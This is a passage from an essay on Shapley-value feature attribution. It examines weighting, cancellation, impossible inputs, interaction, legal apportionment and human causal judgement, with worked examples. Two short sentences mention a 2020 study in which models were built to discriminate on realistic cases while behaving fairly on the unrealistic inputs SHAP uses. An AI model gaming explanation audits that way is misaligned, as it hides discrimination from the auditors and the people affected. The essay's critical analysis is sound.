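| 2 | 3 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 (but-for contrast) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With 20 features, each feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of 524,288 contrasts. The but-for contrast has 5% of the weight, and so does the contrast in which the feature joins first. The remaining 90% goes to contrasts that involve neither the actual case nor the reference.

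*WeightedSHAP* (2022) describes the Shapley value as "a simple average across all marginal contributions", but it uses "marginal contributions" to mean averages over all coalitions of one size. A simple average of the individual contrasts is the Banzhaf value. That would give the but-for contrast a weight of only 1 in 524,288, so the Shapley value gives more weight by comparison to contrasts involving the smallest and largest coalitions.

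This preference for the ends comes from the efficiency axiom, not from any judgement that people find them more interesting. Covert and colleagues point out that the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the methods that use only one end all satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity. Only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. In the loan example, if joining first has weight $w$ and joining last has weight $1-w$, the shares add up to $15w+55(1-w)$, which equals the required 35 only when $w=1/2$.

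Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each of which averages zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is present, so each feature's only nonzero contribution is its but-for contrast, which equals the whole prediction. If there are 20 features and the prediction is 100, each Shapley value is 5. That is a reasonable way to divide 100 among 20 indispensable features, but reading 5 as the effect of removing one feature understates that effect by a factor of 20.

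### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a fraud model adds 10 points of risk when a customer's billing and delivery addresses don't match. The reference customer has not changed either address. The actual customer has moved house and updated both:

| New billing address | New delivery address | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 10 |
| no | yes | 10 |
| yes | yes | 0 |

Changing either address first adds 10 points, and then changing the other removes them. Each address therefore changes the output in all of its contrasts, but both Shapley values are 0.

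Because the two customers have the same risk, a defender can fairly reply that there is no difference for the list as a whole to explain. But the same cancellation can occur when their risks differ. Suppose a new delivery address also adds 20 points, whatever the billing address. The actual customer's risk is now 20 points above the reference, and the Shapley values are 20 for the delivery address and 0 for the billing address. The risk would have been 10 points higher still if the customer had kept the old billing address.

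A Shapley value of zero therefore does not show that a feature had no influence. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) states the common reading that "a value of 0 indicates no contribution". The dummy axiom guarantees only the converse, that a feature with no influence gets zero. This cancellation occurs with a single reference, unlike the one in the bike-rental model, so plotting the attributions for separate references would not reveal it.

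### Inputs that could not exist

Some composite inputs describe cases that are impossible. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with a feature that is the product of two others. A loan model could have a similar problem if it used income, debt and the ratio of debt to income:

| | Income | Debt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| actual applicant | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 |
| reference applicant | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.2 |

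Of the eight composite inputs, only these two are consistent. They differ in all three features, so no marginal contribution compares two possible applicants. Even the but-for contrast for debt involves someone with an income of 40,000, a debt of 10,000 and a ratio of 0.5, although that income and debt give a ratio of 0.25.

Training gives a model little or no information about such inputs. Sarpong and Commey call its behaviour on them "extrapolation, not interpretation". Two models could give the same predictions for every possible applicant and still receive different attributions because their predictions for impossible applicants differ. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Slack and others exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP uses, so the attributions made the models look fair.

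An unfamiliar input may still be possible. In the hiring example from Merrick and Taly, combining features of a man who lifts well with those of a woman who doesn't can produce a woman who lifts well. The applicant pool contains no such woman, but one could easily exist, and an auditor checking for discrimination would want to know how the model treats her.

The way features are added also affects how unrealistic the inputs are. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the Shapley value with integrated gradients, a method that moves all features together gradually from the reference to the actual case. If the reference is a black image, integrated gradients uses dimmer copies of the original picture. The Shapley value uses mixtures of black and original pixels, which they concede are less realistic.

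The main reply is that one can run a model on any input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the model. The numbers cause the output regardless of how the true features are related, so an analyst can change one number without assuming that any person could have the resulting combination.

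This reply shows that every marginal contribution is well defined, and it helps an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses the ratio at all. It is less useful to an applicant who wonders what would happen if she paid off some debt, because that would change the ratio too. The engineer must also be careful, because Slack's models responded differently to realistic and unrealistic inputs.

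Another response is to replace the impossible inputs with plausible ones. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) fills in absent features from the training cases that most resemble the actual case on the present features. But this is a form of conditional filling, so the references can change whenever a feature joins the coalition. The two sides of a comparison may then differ in several features, so the difference in output no longer isolates the effect of a single feature.

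It is unclear whether unrealistic inputs make attributions harder to understand. In the fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, participants gave the best clarity ratings to a version that draws each absent feature independently, ignoring all relationships between features. Its odds of a "clear" rating were 1.52 times the average. A version that draws values uniformly from each feature's range also ignores these relationships, but its odds were only 0.79 times the average. Participants saw the attributions but not the composite inputs, so we cannot infer from their ratings whether they would have accepted the underlying comparisons.

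### How far the first two premises hold

The objection to averaging composite inputs applies whether the Shapley value is calculated over orderings or with one term per coalition, because both formulas use the same composite inputs with the same weights. Defenders can say that an ordering is only a device for calculation, since the applicant's debt and missed payment reached the model together and the coalition formula doesn't use order. This answers only those who mistake an ordering for a sequence of events.

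A stronger reply is that nobody has to read the Shapley value as an average of explanations. Janzing et al. and Covert et al. both describe an equivalent definition, in which the Shapley values are the shares that best approximate the model's outputs for all coalitions by addition, with some coalitions weighted more than others. In the two-feature loan example, the shares must reproduce the 5% and 40% predictions exactly. Shares of 20 and 15 then imply risks of 25% for someone with only a missed payment and 20% for someone with only high debt. The model's outputs for these two cases are 15% and 10%, but no other split of the 35-point difference has a smaller total squared error.

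On this reading, the first premise describes just one possible interpretation of the Shapley value. But to be a good summary, the value still has to be a good approximation, and here it is off by 10 points for both intermediate applicants.

The average might also measure robustness, meaning how far a feature's effect holds up as the other features change, but it does so poorly by itself. The average is zero both for a feature that never matters and for one that adds 10 points in half the cases and removes 10 in the other half. It also covers only mixtures of the actual case and the reference, which may not be the circumstances likely to arise. Whether people average in this way when they judge causes is a separate, empirical question.

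Gosiewska and Biecek propose calculating the contributions for a sample of orderings and showing their spread. For the loan applicant, the spread would show that the missed payment adds at least 10 points at either level of debt, which cannot be inferred from the Shapley value of 20 alone.

The second premise, that the averaging follows a fixed rule regardless of who asks, is true once someone has chosen the reference and listed the features, but the list affects the weights. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of one feature and using conditional filling, so that knowing either copy is as good as knowing both. Suppose the bank records the debt twice, and the loan table gives the average output for each combination of known facts. The missed payment's share rises from 20 points to 23.3, and the two copies of the debt get 5.8 each, or 11.7 together instead of 15. The model's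 predictions for possible applicants have not changed, but the comparison in which the missed payment adds 30 points now has a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

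## Splitting an outcome among causes that interact

Recording the debt twice changed the attributions because either copy alone has the same effect as both together. Kumar and colleagues' main example against averaging has a similar structure. Beetles of a certain species grow longer wings than normal if they live in warm conditions and carry at least one of two mutations. On the view Kumar and colleagues adopt, the best explanation of a beetle's long wings cites the warmth and neither mutation. They call this "fundamentally at odds" with an additive split of the outcome among all three causes.

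The argument relies on the difference between necessary and sufficient causes. A cause is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. Warmth is necessary for long wings but not sufficient, because a warm beetle with neither mutation has normal wings. Neither mutation is necessary, because the other can take its place, and each is sufficient only if the beetle is warm.

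The example comes from Miller, who uses it to illustrate Lipton's view that necessary causes make better explanations than sufficient ones. Miller cites no experiment for this, so the example isn't evidence about what people say. Miller's foil, "a beetle whose wings would not change", is also vague. It could be a cool beetle with the same mutations or a warm beetle without them. Lipton's difference condition makes warmth the explanation in the first case and the mutations in the second.

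### The beetle's Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues don't specify how to measure the worth of a coalition, so they don't calculate any shares. The obvious choice is an output of 1 for long wings and 0 for normal wings. Suppose the actual beetle is warm and has both mutations, M1 and M2, and the reference beetle is cool and has neither. In each ordering, one feature changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit:

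| Ordering | Feature that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| warmth, M1, M2 | M1 |
| warmth, M2, M1 | M2 |
| M1, warmth, M2 | warmth |
| M2, warmth, M1 | warmth |
| M1, M2, warmth | warmth |
| M2, M1, warmth | warmth |

The Shapley values are 2/3 for warmth and 1/6 for each mutation, so the necessary cause does rank first.

This holds for any yes-or-no outcome that adding features can bring about but never undo. Suppose A is necessary and B is not. In any ordering where B gets the credit, A must already be present. If A and B swap places, the outcome can't occur until A arrives, so A gets the credit instead. A therefore gets the credit at least as often as B. A also gets the credit whenever it comes last, while B never gets the credit when it comes last, so A's share is strictly larger.

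The sizes of the shares are harder to defend. Suppose the beetle carries $k$ mutations, any one of which is enough in the warm. Warmth gets the credit unless it comes before all of them, so its share is $k/(k+1)$:

| Mutations | Warmth | Each mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/90 |

Warmth is equally necessary in every row, since a cool beetle never has long wings. Its share can also fall. If long wings required warmth, damp air, plenty of food and at least one of two mutations, warmth would get only 3/10.

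The but-for contrasts show the dependence directly. They are 1 for warmth and 0 for each mutation when there are two or more mutations. But a reader who saw only these numbers might think the mutations are irrelevant, even though a warm beetle with no mutations would have normal wings. Each mutation's Shapley share of 1/6 at least shows that it matters.

Even the ranking depends on the details of the case. On Miller's account, warmth is the better explanation "even if we know that the cause was M1". Suppose the beetle carries only M1. Compared with the same reference as before, warmth and M1 now get 1/2 each, because this beetle needed both. Warmth differs from M1 because other beetles can get long wings through M2, but none of the composite inputs contains M2. If the reference is instead a cool beetle with only M2, warmth gets 5/6, M1 gets 1/3 and the lack of M2 gets −1/6. Warmth ranks first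 again, but only because the chosen reference has M2.

### Opposite roles with equal shares

Miller also reports the philosopher James Woodward's view that people prefer causes that bring about an effect without help. On this view, if a third mutation, M3, produced long wings at any temperature, people would cite it rather than warmth plus another mutation. The Shapley values again rank the preferred cause first. For a warm beetle with all three mutations, compared with a cool beetle with none, they are 7/12 for M3, 3/12 for warmth, and 1/12 each for M1 and M2.

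*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same four numbers. The model outputs yes if feature 1 is present together with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4. It ignores features 5 and 6. The actual case has all six features, and the reference lacks the first five. The Shapley values for features 1 to 6 are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12, 0 and 0.

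Albini and colleagues compare these values with a simpler measure, which gives an equal share to each feature that differs between the two cases. That measure gives 1/5 to each of the first five features, including the one the model ignores, so the Shapley values are more informative.

But the top feature has opposite roles in the two examples. M3 is sufficient but not necessary for long wings, while feature 1 is necessary but not sufficient for a yes. The shares match because each rule turns into the other if we swap "and" with "or" throughout. This swap never changes the Shapley values, because the feature that gets the credit in an ordering under one rule gets it in the reverse ordering under the other, and both orderings have the same weight.

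The original beetle example has such a counterpart, in which long wings require either warmth or both mutations. The shares are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, although warmth is no longer necessary.

Someone who wants to act on an explanation can't tell from a feature's Shapley value alone whether changing that feature would change the decision. Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have missed a payment and also have either high debt or a new job. An applicant with all three problems could get the loan by clearing the missed payment. If the bank instead refuses applicants who have either missed a payment or have both high debt and a new job, she would still be refused after clearing it. The missed payment has a Shapley value of 2/3 under both policies.

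The two roles are easy to confuse. Feature 1 is necessary for the original yes, so removing it is sufficient to produce a no. Albini and colleagues write that restoring it in the reference case would bring back the original decision, but it wouldn't, because features 2, 3 and 4 would still be missing.

### Features that multiply and features that repeat

In the product model from the previous section, where every feature averages zero, the features share the prediction equally, whatever their values. If two features have the values 50 and 2, their product is 100 and each gets 50. Kumar and colleagues object that the split is equal even when one value is much larger than the other. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative here as an equal split would be for a linear model.

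An equal split isn't obviously wrong in this case. Setting either feature to zero would remove the whole product, and 50 may be larger than 2 only because of the units. The equality also depends on the reference. If both features had a reference value of 1, the larger feature would get 73.5 of the 99 points to divide and the smaller would get 25.5. The product model is better evidence that shares depend on the reference than that they always ignore size.

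The duplicated debt raises a different problem, how to count the causes. Adding a second mutation to the beetle raises warmth's share from 1/2 to 2/3, for the same reason that a second copy of the debt raised the missed payment's share. A biologist who recorded "carries a long-wing mutation" as one feature would report 1/2 for warmth, while one who listed the two mutations separately would report 2/3 for the same beetle.

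Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect an audit for discrimination. Suppose one feature is a protected characteristic, such as sex, and another is a perfect proxy for it. If the protected characteristic replaced debt in the loan example, its share would fall from 15 points to 5.8 once the auditor also listed the proxy, even though the model had not changed.

### Whether interacting causes have shares at all

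Doubts about dividing an effect among its causes are much older than machine learning. In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), Mill held that the cause of an event is, strictly speaking, the whole set of conditions that produced it. People call one condition "the cause", but the others are just as indispensable. On this view, warmth and a mutation are parts of one cause, and it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the wings each produced.

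Mill did think that some joint effects are sums. In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, he argues that a joint effect can look quite unlike the effects of the separate causes and still be their sum, once we count opposing effects as negative. He contrasts this with chemistry, where a compound can have properties that neither ingredient has. An additive model fits Mill's description of sums, and every ordering then gives the same shares. The beetle is closer to the chemical case, since neither warmth nor a mutation affects the wings on its own.

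In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argues more directly against splitting. If causes interact to produce an event, Lewontin writes, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to them. When two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to measure their contributions. Lewontin considers it even more absurd to ask what proportion of a plant's height is due to fertiliser and what proportion to water.

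In the loan example, this argument applies only to the 20 points that appear when both features are present. The Shapley value splits those points equally, but there is no equivalent of counting bricks that would show an equal split is right.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that it doesn't measure contributions in that sense. It would give the man who mixes the mortar and the man who lays the bricks half the credit each, because there would be no wall without both. This is consistent and avoids the absurdity of comparing volumes. But the equal split then means only that the two men were equally indispensable, which would be clearer in words.

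Lewontin also criticises the usual way around the problem, which is close to what SHAP does. Geneticists who cannot divide a person's height between genes and environment often divide the person's deviation from the average height instead. Lewontin objects that they are answering a different question, and that the results depend on which genes and environments are common. For example, one genotype may do better than another at low temperatures and worse at high ones. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis would show a strong advantage for the first genotype, although neither is better across the whole range.

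Lewontin's alternative is the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The table of four predicted default risks is the equivalent for the loan model. With two features, there seems to be little reason to prefer the Shapley values to that table, which is just as short and leaves nothing out. But a table for ten yes-or-no features would have 1,024 rows, so people would need some kind of summary.

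### Degrees of causation

Philosophers also disagree about whether one cause of an event can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas argues that it can, and notes that people often ask, for example, which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Causal Contribution* that causation itself has no degrees, but that the causes that together bring about an effect can contribute to different extents.

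In *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, Sartorio challenges the idea that one cause can contribute more than another to an outcome. The post discusses war, where some theorists hold that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. *More of a Cause?* (2019), the paper behind the post, calls the appearance of degrees an illusion. Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, summarise the central example, in which two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and, depending on the version, either bullet would have been enough to kill or both were needed.

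If causes contribute more the closer they are to being necessary, each assassin contributes more in the version where both bullets are needed. If causes contribute more the closer they are to being sufficient, each assassin contributes more in the version where one bullet would have been enough. Sartorio sees no general way to choose between these standards. The Shapley value gives each assassin 1/2 in both versions, so it favours neither standard but also doesn't reflect the difference that the example is about.

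Illari and colleagues reply that degrees of causation can be useful without a unique correct measure. They give the example of a British map of the causes of obesity, which has 108 factors and about 300 links. Nobody can understand or act on such a map without some idea of which factors matter most. This is a good argument for ranking causes, and it also applies to models with hundreds of features, but the ranking doesn't have to use the Shapley value. Illari and colleagues also agree with Sartorio that degrees of causation cannot settle degrees of moral responsibility.

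Degrees also don't have to add up to a fixed total. Miller describes a measure of responsibility by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which equals $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the cause. For the beetle with two mutations, the outcome already depends on warmth, so warmth gets 1. The outcome depends on M1 only once M2 is gone, and vice versa, so each mutation gets 1/2. The three degrees add up to 2. With nine mutations, warmth would still get 1, and each mutation would get 1/9.

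This measure can also distinguish the two rules that the Shapley value treats alike. If warmth alone, or both mutations together, were enough to produce long wings, warmth would get 1/2 instead of 1. So someone who believes in degrees of causation and thinks necessary causes deserve the most emphasis still has a reason to reject an additive split.

### When something has to be divided

Sometimes people have to divide an outcome among its causes even when the causes interact. A court that orders several wrongdoers to compensate a victim must set amounts that add up to the loss. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, model such cases as cooperative games in which a coalition's worth is the damage its members would have caused without the others. The efficiency axiom is clearly justified here, because the victim should recover the full loss and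 no more.

If no damage would have occurred without every one of the wrongful acts, the Shapley value makes all the wrongdoers pay equally. The calculation is more interesting when one person injures the victim and another makes the injury worse. Suppose the first causes damage $d_1$ and the second adds $d_2$. The second act would have caused no damage without the first, so the payments are

$$x_1=d_1+\tfrac12 d_2,\qquad x_2=\tfrac12 d_2.$$

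The first wrongdoer shares the cost of the later damage, but the second pays nothing for damage that had already happened. If a third wrongdoer added further damage, all three would share the cost of that addition equally.

Ferey and Dehez compare this with a 2001 English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, a bank employee whose leg was weak from childhood polio, tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, and the hospital for the remaining 75% of the second.

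| | Bank | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 |
| Shapley value with equal weights | £109,949 | £56,004 |

Ferey and Dehez describe the court's reasoning as a weighted Shapley value, in which some players get a larger share of what they produce together. The case is weak evidence that courts think this way, since any division of the £112,008 between two parties corresponds to some pair of weights. But it does show a court dividing harm that neither party would have caused alone. The court chose its percentages by comparing how responsible the two parties were, which the formula cannot determine.

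Ferey and Dehez also propose limits on what each wrongdoer should pay. The minimum is the damage the person would have caused alone, and the maximum is the damage the person's participation added. In the loan example, the limits are 10 and 30 points for the missed payment and 5 and 25 for the debt. The Shapley values, 20 and 15, are the midpoints of these two ranges.

The beetle's Shapley values break these limits. Removing either mutation alone changes nothing, so the maximum for each mutation is 0 and warmth must be credited with the whole outcome. For two assassins who each fire a fatal bullet, the limits contradict each other, because each assassin would have caused the whole harm alone but added nothing to what the other did. The argument from fair limits therefore supports the Shapley value best when causes need each other, and fails when they can replace each other. In *Overdetermined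 Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez treat replaceable causes separately but still use the Shapley value to divide the damages.

Courts may also want to discourage carelessness, and the case for the Shapley value is less settled for that purpose. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the Shapley value gives potential injurers the best incentives. Ferey and Dehez warn that the best incentives may require wrongdoers together to pay more than the total loss, which is impossible if their shares must add up to that loss.

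A court has to assign all of the damages to someone, but an explanation of a prediction seldom has to assign the whole outcome to individual causes. It can attribute 20 of the applicant's 35 points to the combination and leave them undivided. The comparison with damages is closer for something like a financial report, where a manager has to assign every part of a change in profit to a department.

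### Reporting the interaction separately

For two features, the interaction is their joint effect minus their two separate effects. In the loan example, the bank could report 10 points for the missed payment, 5 for the debt and 20 for having both. Gosiewska and Biecek developed a method that looks for such interactions and reports the important ones as single items. For the two-year-old boy on the Titanic, it gives one contribution for his sex and one for the combination of his age and class, so the reader no longer has to decide whether second class helped or harmed him.

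With more than two features, the interaction between a pair can depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every coalition of the remaining features:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

For the beetle, the index is 1/2 for warmth with either mutation and −1/2 for the two mutations together. A positive value means the features mostly reinforce each other, and a negative value means they mostly substitute for each other. If warmth alone, or both mutations together, were enough for long wings, all three signs would be reversed but the Shapley values would be the same. For the two assassins, the index is 1 when both bullets are needed and −1 when either is enough. The index therefore distinguishes necessary causes from sufficient ones, which the Shapley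 values do not.

However, it does so with another average. Warmth and M1 have an interaction of 1 when M2 is absent and 0 when M2 is present, so the reported value of 1/2 describes neither situation. An exact account would list what each combination adds beyond its parts. For the beetle, that is 1 for warmth with M1, 1 for warmth with M2, and −1 for all three together, which corrects for counting the long wings twice. The Shapley value divides each amount equally among the features involved, so warmth gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.

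The exact list is short for the beetle, but with ten features it can have 1,023 entries. Reporting only single features and pairs would reduce it to 55, still far more than the one or two causes that people usually cite.

The four researchers who raised the beetle objection proposed a more compact addition in 2021, in a paper called *Shapley Residuals*. The idea is to measure how far a feature is from having one constant effect. If the missed payment always added the same amount, we could give every coalition a score that rose by that amount when the missed payment joined and stayed still when the debt joined. In the loan example no such score exists, because the full coalition would need a score of 10 by one route and 30 by the other. The best one can do is to find the scores with the smallest total squared error:

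| Step | Required change | Change in best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment joins first | 10 | 15 |
| debt joins after it | 0 | 5 |
| debt joins first | 0 | −5 |
| missed payment joins after it | 30 | 25 |

Both routes now end at 20, the missed payment's Shapley value. The residual is the set of remaining errors, which here are 5 points at every step. If the two features did not interact, all the errors would be zero.

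A bank could report the overall size of each feature's residual next to its share, as a warning that the feature's effect depends on the others. The size doesn't show which other features are involved, or whether they reinforce the feature or make it redundant. For the two assassins, the residuals are the same size whether one bullet was enough to kill the victim or both were needed.

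## How people select causes, and how their judgements compare with Shapley values

The Shapley value gives each of the two assassins half the credit, whether both bullets were needed or either was enough. People's causal judgements are more sensitive to that difference. In several experiments, people gave more weight to either the likelier or the less likely of two causes, depending on whether both causes were needed or either was enough. These experiments are relevant to the objection's third premise, that people find only some contrasts meaningful.

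Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for judging some of an event's known causes to be more important than others. In experiments, participants already know how the causes produce the outcome. Most experiments ask them to rate how strongly they agree that the outcome happened because of each cause, rather than to pick a single one.

### Unlikely causes and likely causes

*Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) describes a much-studied example in which a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but in practice both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. People tend to say that the professor caused the problem, but they are less inclined to say so when professors are allowed to take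 pens too. Professors usually take pens in both versions, so the difference comes from the rule and not from how often they do it.

When an outcome needs two causes, people give more weight to the one that was less likely or that broke a rule. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe found in 2017 that this preference reverses when either cause would have been enough. Their participants rated how far they agreed that one event caused another on a seven-point scale, according to Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) describes one of the scenarios, in which a faulty computer deletes some emails if anyone logs in, and two employees log in at the same moment. People regard the employee who had permission to log in as more of a cause than the one who did not. If they simply wanted to blame the rule-breaker, they would give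 more weight to the employee without permission.

Morris and three co-authors measured these effects more finely in 2019. *When do we think that X caused Y?* (Quillien, 2020) describes their design. Participants read that Joe draws one ball from each of two boxes without looking. He wins a dollar if he gets a green ball from the first box and a blue ball from the second, and he gets both. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that his first choice caused him to win. The researchers varied the proportions of green and blue balls separately, from 10% to 100%. Other participants read the same story, except that either ball was enough to win.

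| Change in the boxes | Rating of the green ball when both are needed | Rating of the green ball when either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| green balls become more common | falls | rises |
| blue balls become more common | rises | falls |

The effect in the bottom right cell is weak. It comes mostly from cases where Joe was certain to draw a blue ball, and it did not appear in an earlier study with less statistical power. The other three effects are better established. Together they rule out a general preference for surprising causes, because the green ball's rating rises with its probability when either ball is enough.

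### The counterfactual effect size model

Quillien's explanation is that people look for causes that would bring about the outcome in a wide range of circumstances. To find them, people imagine other ways events could have gone. The counterfactual effect size model turns this idea into a calculation. Quillien and Lucas later added a rule for which alternatives people imagine.

Their example is a version of Joe's game. One ball in ten in the first box is green, and four in ten in the second box are blue. Alice draws a green ball and a blue ball and wins. The model scores the green ball in three steps:

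1. Imagine many alternative rounds. In each round, each draw gives a coloured ball with probability $s \times \text{actual value} + (1-s) \times \text{prior probability}$. The actual value is 1 if the ball was coloured and 0 if it was not.
2. In each imagined round, change the first draw and see whether the result of the game changes. Average these effects over all the rounds.
3. Multiply the average by the standard deviation of the cause and divide it by the standard deviation of the outcome. This makes the score independent of units, as in the effect sizes that scientists report.

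The number $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the imagined rounds match what happened. The green ball appears in 55% of them when $s=0.5$, but in only 10% when $s=0$, as if people ignored what Alice drew.

Both examples here use $s=0$. If Alice needs both balls to win, the green ball matters only when she also has a blue one, which happens in 40% of the imagined rounds, so its average effect is 0.4. The blue ball's average effect is 0.1. The standard deviations are 0.30 for green, 0.49 for blue and 0.20 for winning, so the scores are about 0.61 for green and 0.25 for blue. If either ball is enough, each matters only when the other is missing. The average effects are then 0.6 for green and 0.9 for blue, and the scores are about 0.36 and 0.88. As in the experiments, the less likely ball (green) scores higher when Alice needs both, and the more likely ball (blue) scores higher when either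 is enough.

In games like these, where nothing influences both a cause and the outcome, the score equals the correlation between the two across the imagined rounds.

This model also averages over imagined cases, including many in which both draws differ from the actual ones. If it is even roughly right, averaging alone does not distinguish Shapley values from human judgement. Quillien and Lucas also suggest why people might average. A forest fire needed both oxygen and lightning, so the but-for contrast treats the two alike. Someone has to imagine days without lightning to notice that oxygen rarely leads to a fire. This at least partly answers Kumar and colleagues' complaint that it is unclear why anyone would average over contrasts.

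The main rival is the necessity-sufficiency model, which Icard, Kominsky and Knobe proposed. A cause's necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without it in the actual case, and 0 otherwise. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it would bring about the outcome in an imagined case that lacks both. If people imagine the cause with probability $P$, its score is

$$(1-P)\times\text{necessity}+P\times\text{sufficiency}.$$

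In Alice's game with $s=0$, the scores are 0.94 for green and 0.64 for blue when both are needed, and 0.10 for green and 0.40 for blue when either is enough. The two models agree on the ranking of the balls in each game, so games with only two causes are a poor way to tell the models apart.

### Four experiments with more than two causes

Quillien and Lucas therefore designed more complicated games. In the first, a player draws from four urns and needs at least three coloured balls to win. Two of the urns give a coloured ball 10% of the time and the other two 90% of the time. The player gets four coloured balls, so no single draw is necessary. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts higher ratings for the likely draws, but the 37 participants rated the unlikely draws higher, as the effect size model predicts.

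The second game has three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of giving a coloured ball, and the player needs two coloured balls to win. When all three balls were coloured, 191 participants gave the highest rating to the draw with the 50% chance. In many imagined rounds, the 5% urn gives a black ball and the 95% urn gives a coloured one, so the result depends on the 50% urn. Another 197 participants saw a round in which the 95% urn gave a black ball, and they gave the highest rating to the 5% draw. The rules and chances were the same in both rounds, so the change shows that people also take account of what actually happened.

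In the third game, the player needs an orange ball and at least one purple ball. The orange urn has a 95% chance of success, and the two purple urns have chances of 90% and 5%. The structure matches the beetle example, with orange in place of warmth. When all three draws succeeded, the 545 participants rated the orange ball highest, which fits the view that people prefer the necessary cause. But when the 90% urn failed, they rated the purple ball from the 5% urn above the orange one. By analogy, if mutation M1 were rare and warm conditions common, people might well cite M1 for a beetle that carried only that mutation. On Miller's account, they would still cite the warmth. The necessity-sufficiency model fitted these ratings slightly better than the effect size model did.

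The fourth experiment used videos of a simple pinball game. A flipper at the top sends the ball to one side, where a second flipper knocks it into a bucket. A third flipper on the other side never touches the ball. The 357 participants rated to what extent the player won because of the top flipper. The average rating was 7.11 when the third flipper pointed away from a bucket, but 4.95 when it pointed towards one, because the player would then have won either way. Ratings also depended slightly on which way the third flipper usually pointed.

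These results support only a weaker form of the third premise. People clearly give some contrasts more weight than others, but they seem to use more than the nearest ones. They gave substantial ratings to draws that made no difference in the but-for contrast, and the usual position of a flipper that the ball never reached affected their answers. Quillien and Lucas also tried a version of their model that keeps only the imagined wins and losses closest to the actual round, but it could not reproduce the ratings in the last three experiments.

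The evidence about which contrasts participants had in mind is indirect, because they only rated causes and the researchers inferred the contrasts from how well a model fitted the ratings. Quillien and Lucas do not insist that people draw samples in their heads. The method may also understate how selective people are, because participants had to rate every successful draw, whereas in conversation they might have mentioned only one.

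### Shapley values for the two-box game

The Shapley values below were calculated for this reference; Quillien and Lucas did not calculate any for Alice's game. The output is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the "population" is all possible rounds, each weighted by its probability.

| Method | Both needed: green | Both needed: blue | Either enough: green | Either enough: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
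| Shapley value, one reference with no coloured balls | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value, population | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| effect size model, $s=0$ | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| effect size model, $s=0.73$ | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The value 0.73 is the one that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's last three experiments.

With a single reference, the chances play no part in the calculation and the balls always get equal shares. With the population, the Shapley values look much like human judgements when both balls are needed. If green balls have probability $p$ and blue balls $q$, the green ball's Shapley value is

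$$\tfrac12(1-p)(1+q)\ \text{ if both are needed},\qquad \tfrac12(1-p)(1-q)\ \text{ if either is enough}.$$

The first formula falls as green balls become more common and rises as blue ones do, which matches both effects in Joe's game. The second falls as blue balls become more common, which matches the weak effect. But it also falls as green balls become more common, whereas people's ratings rise. The second formula also gives the two balls equal shares, whatever their chances.

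We can see where this difference comes from by calculating the Shapley value in another way. Suppose each feature joins the coalition at a random moment between 0 and 1. All orderings are then equally likely, and when a feature joins at moment $s$, each of the others is already present with probability $s$. The features that are present have their actual values. If features are independent, the absent ones have values drawn separately from the population. The effect size model generates imagined rounds by the same rule, but it uses a single $s$, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every $s$ from 0 to 1.

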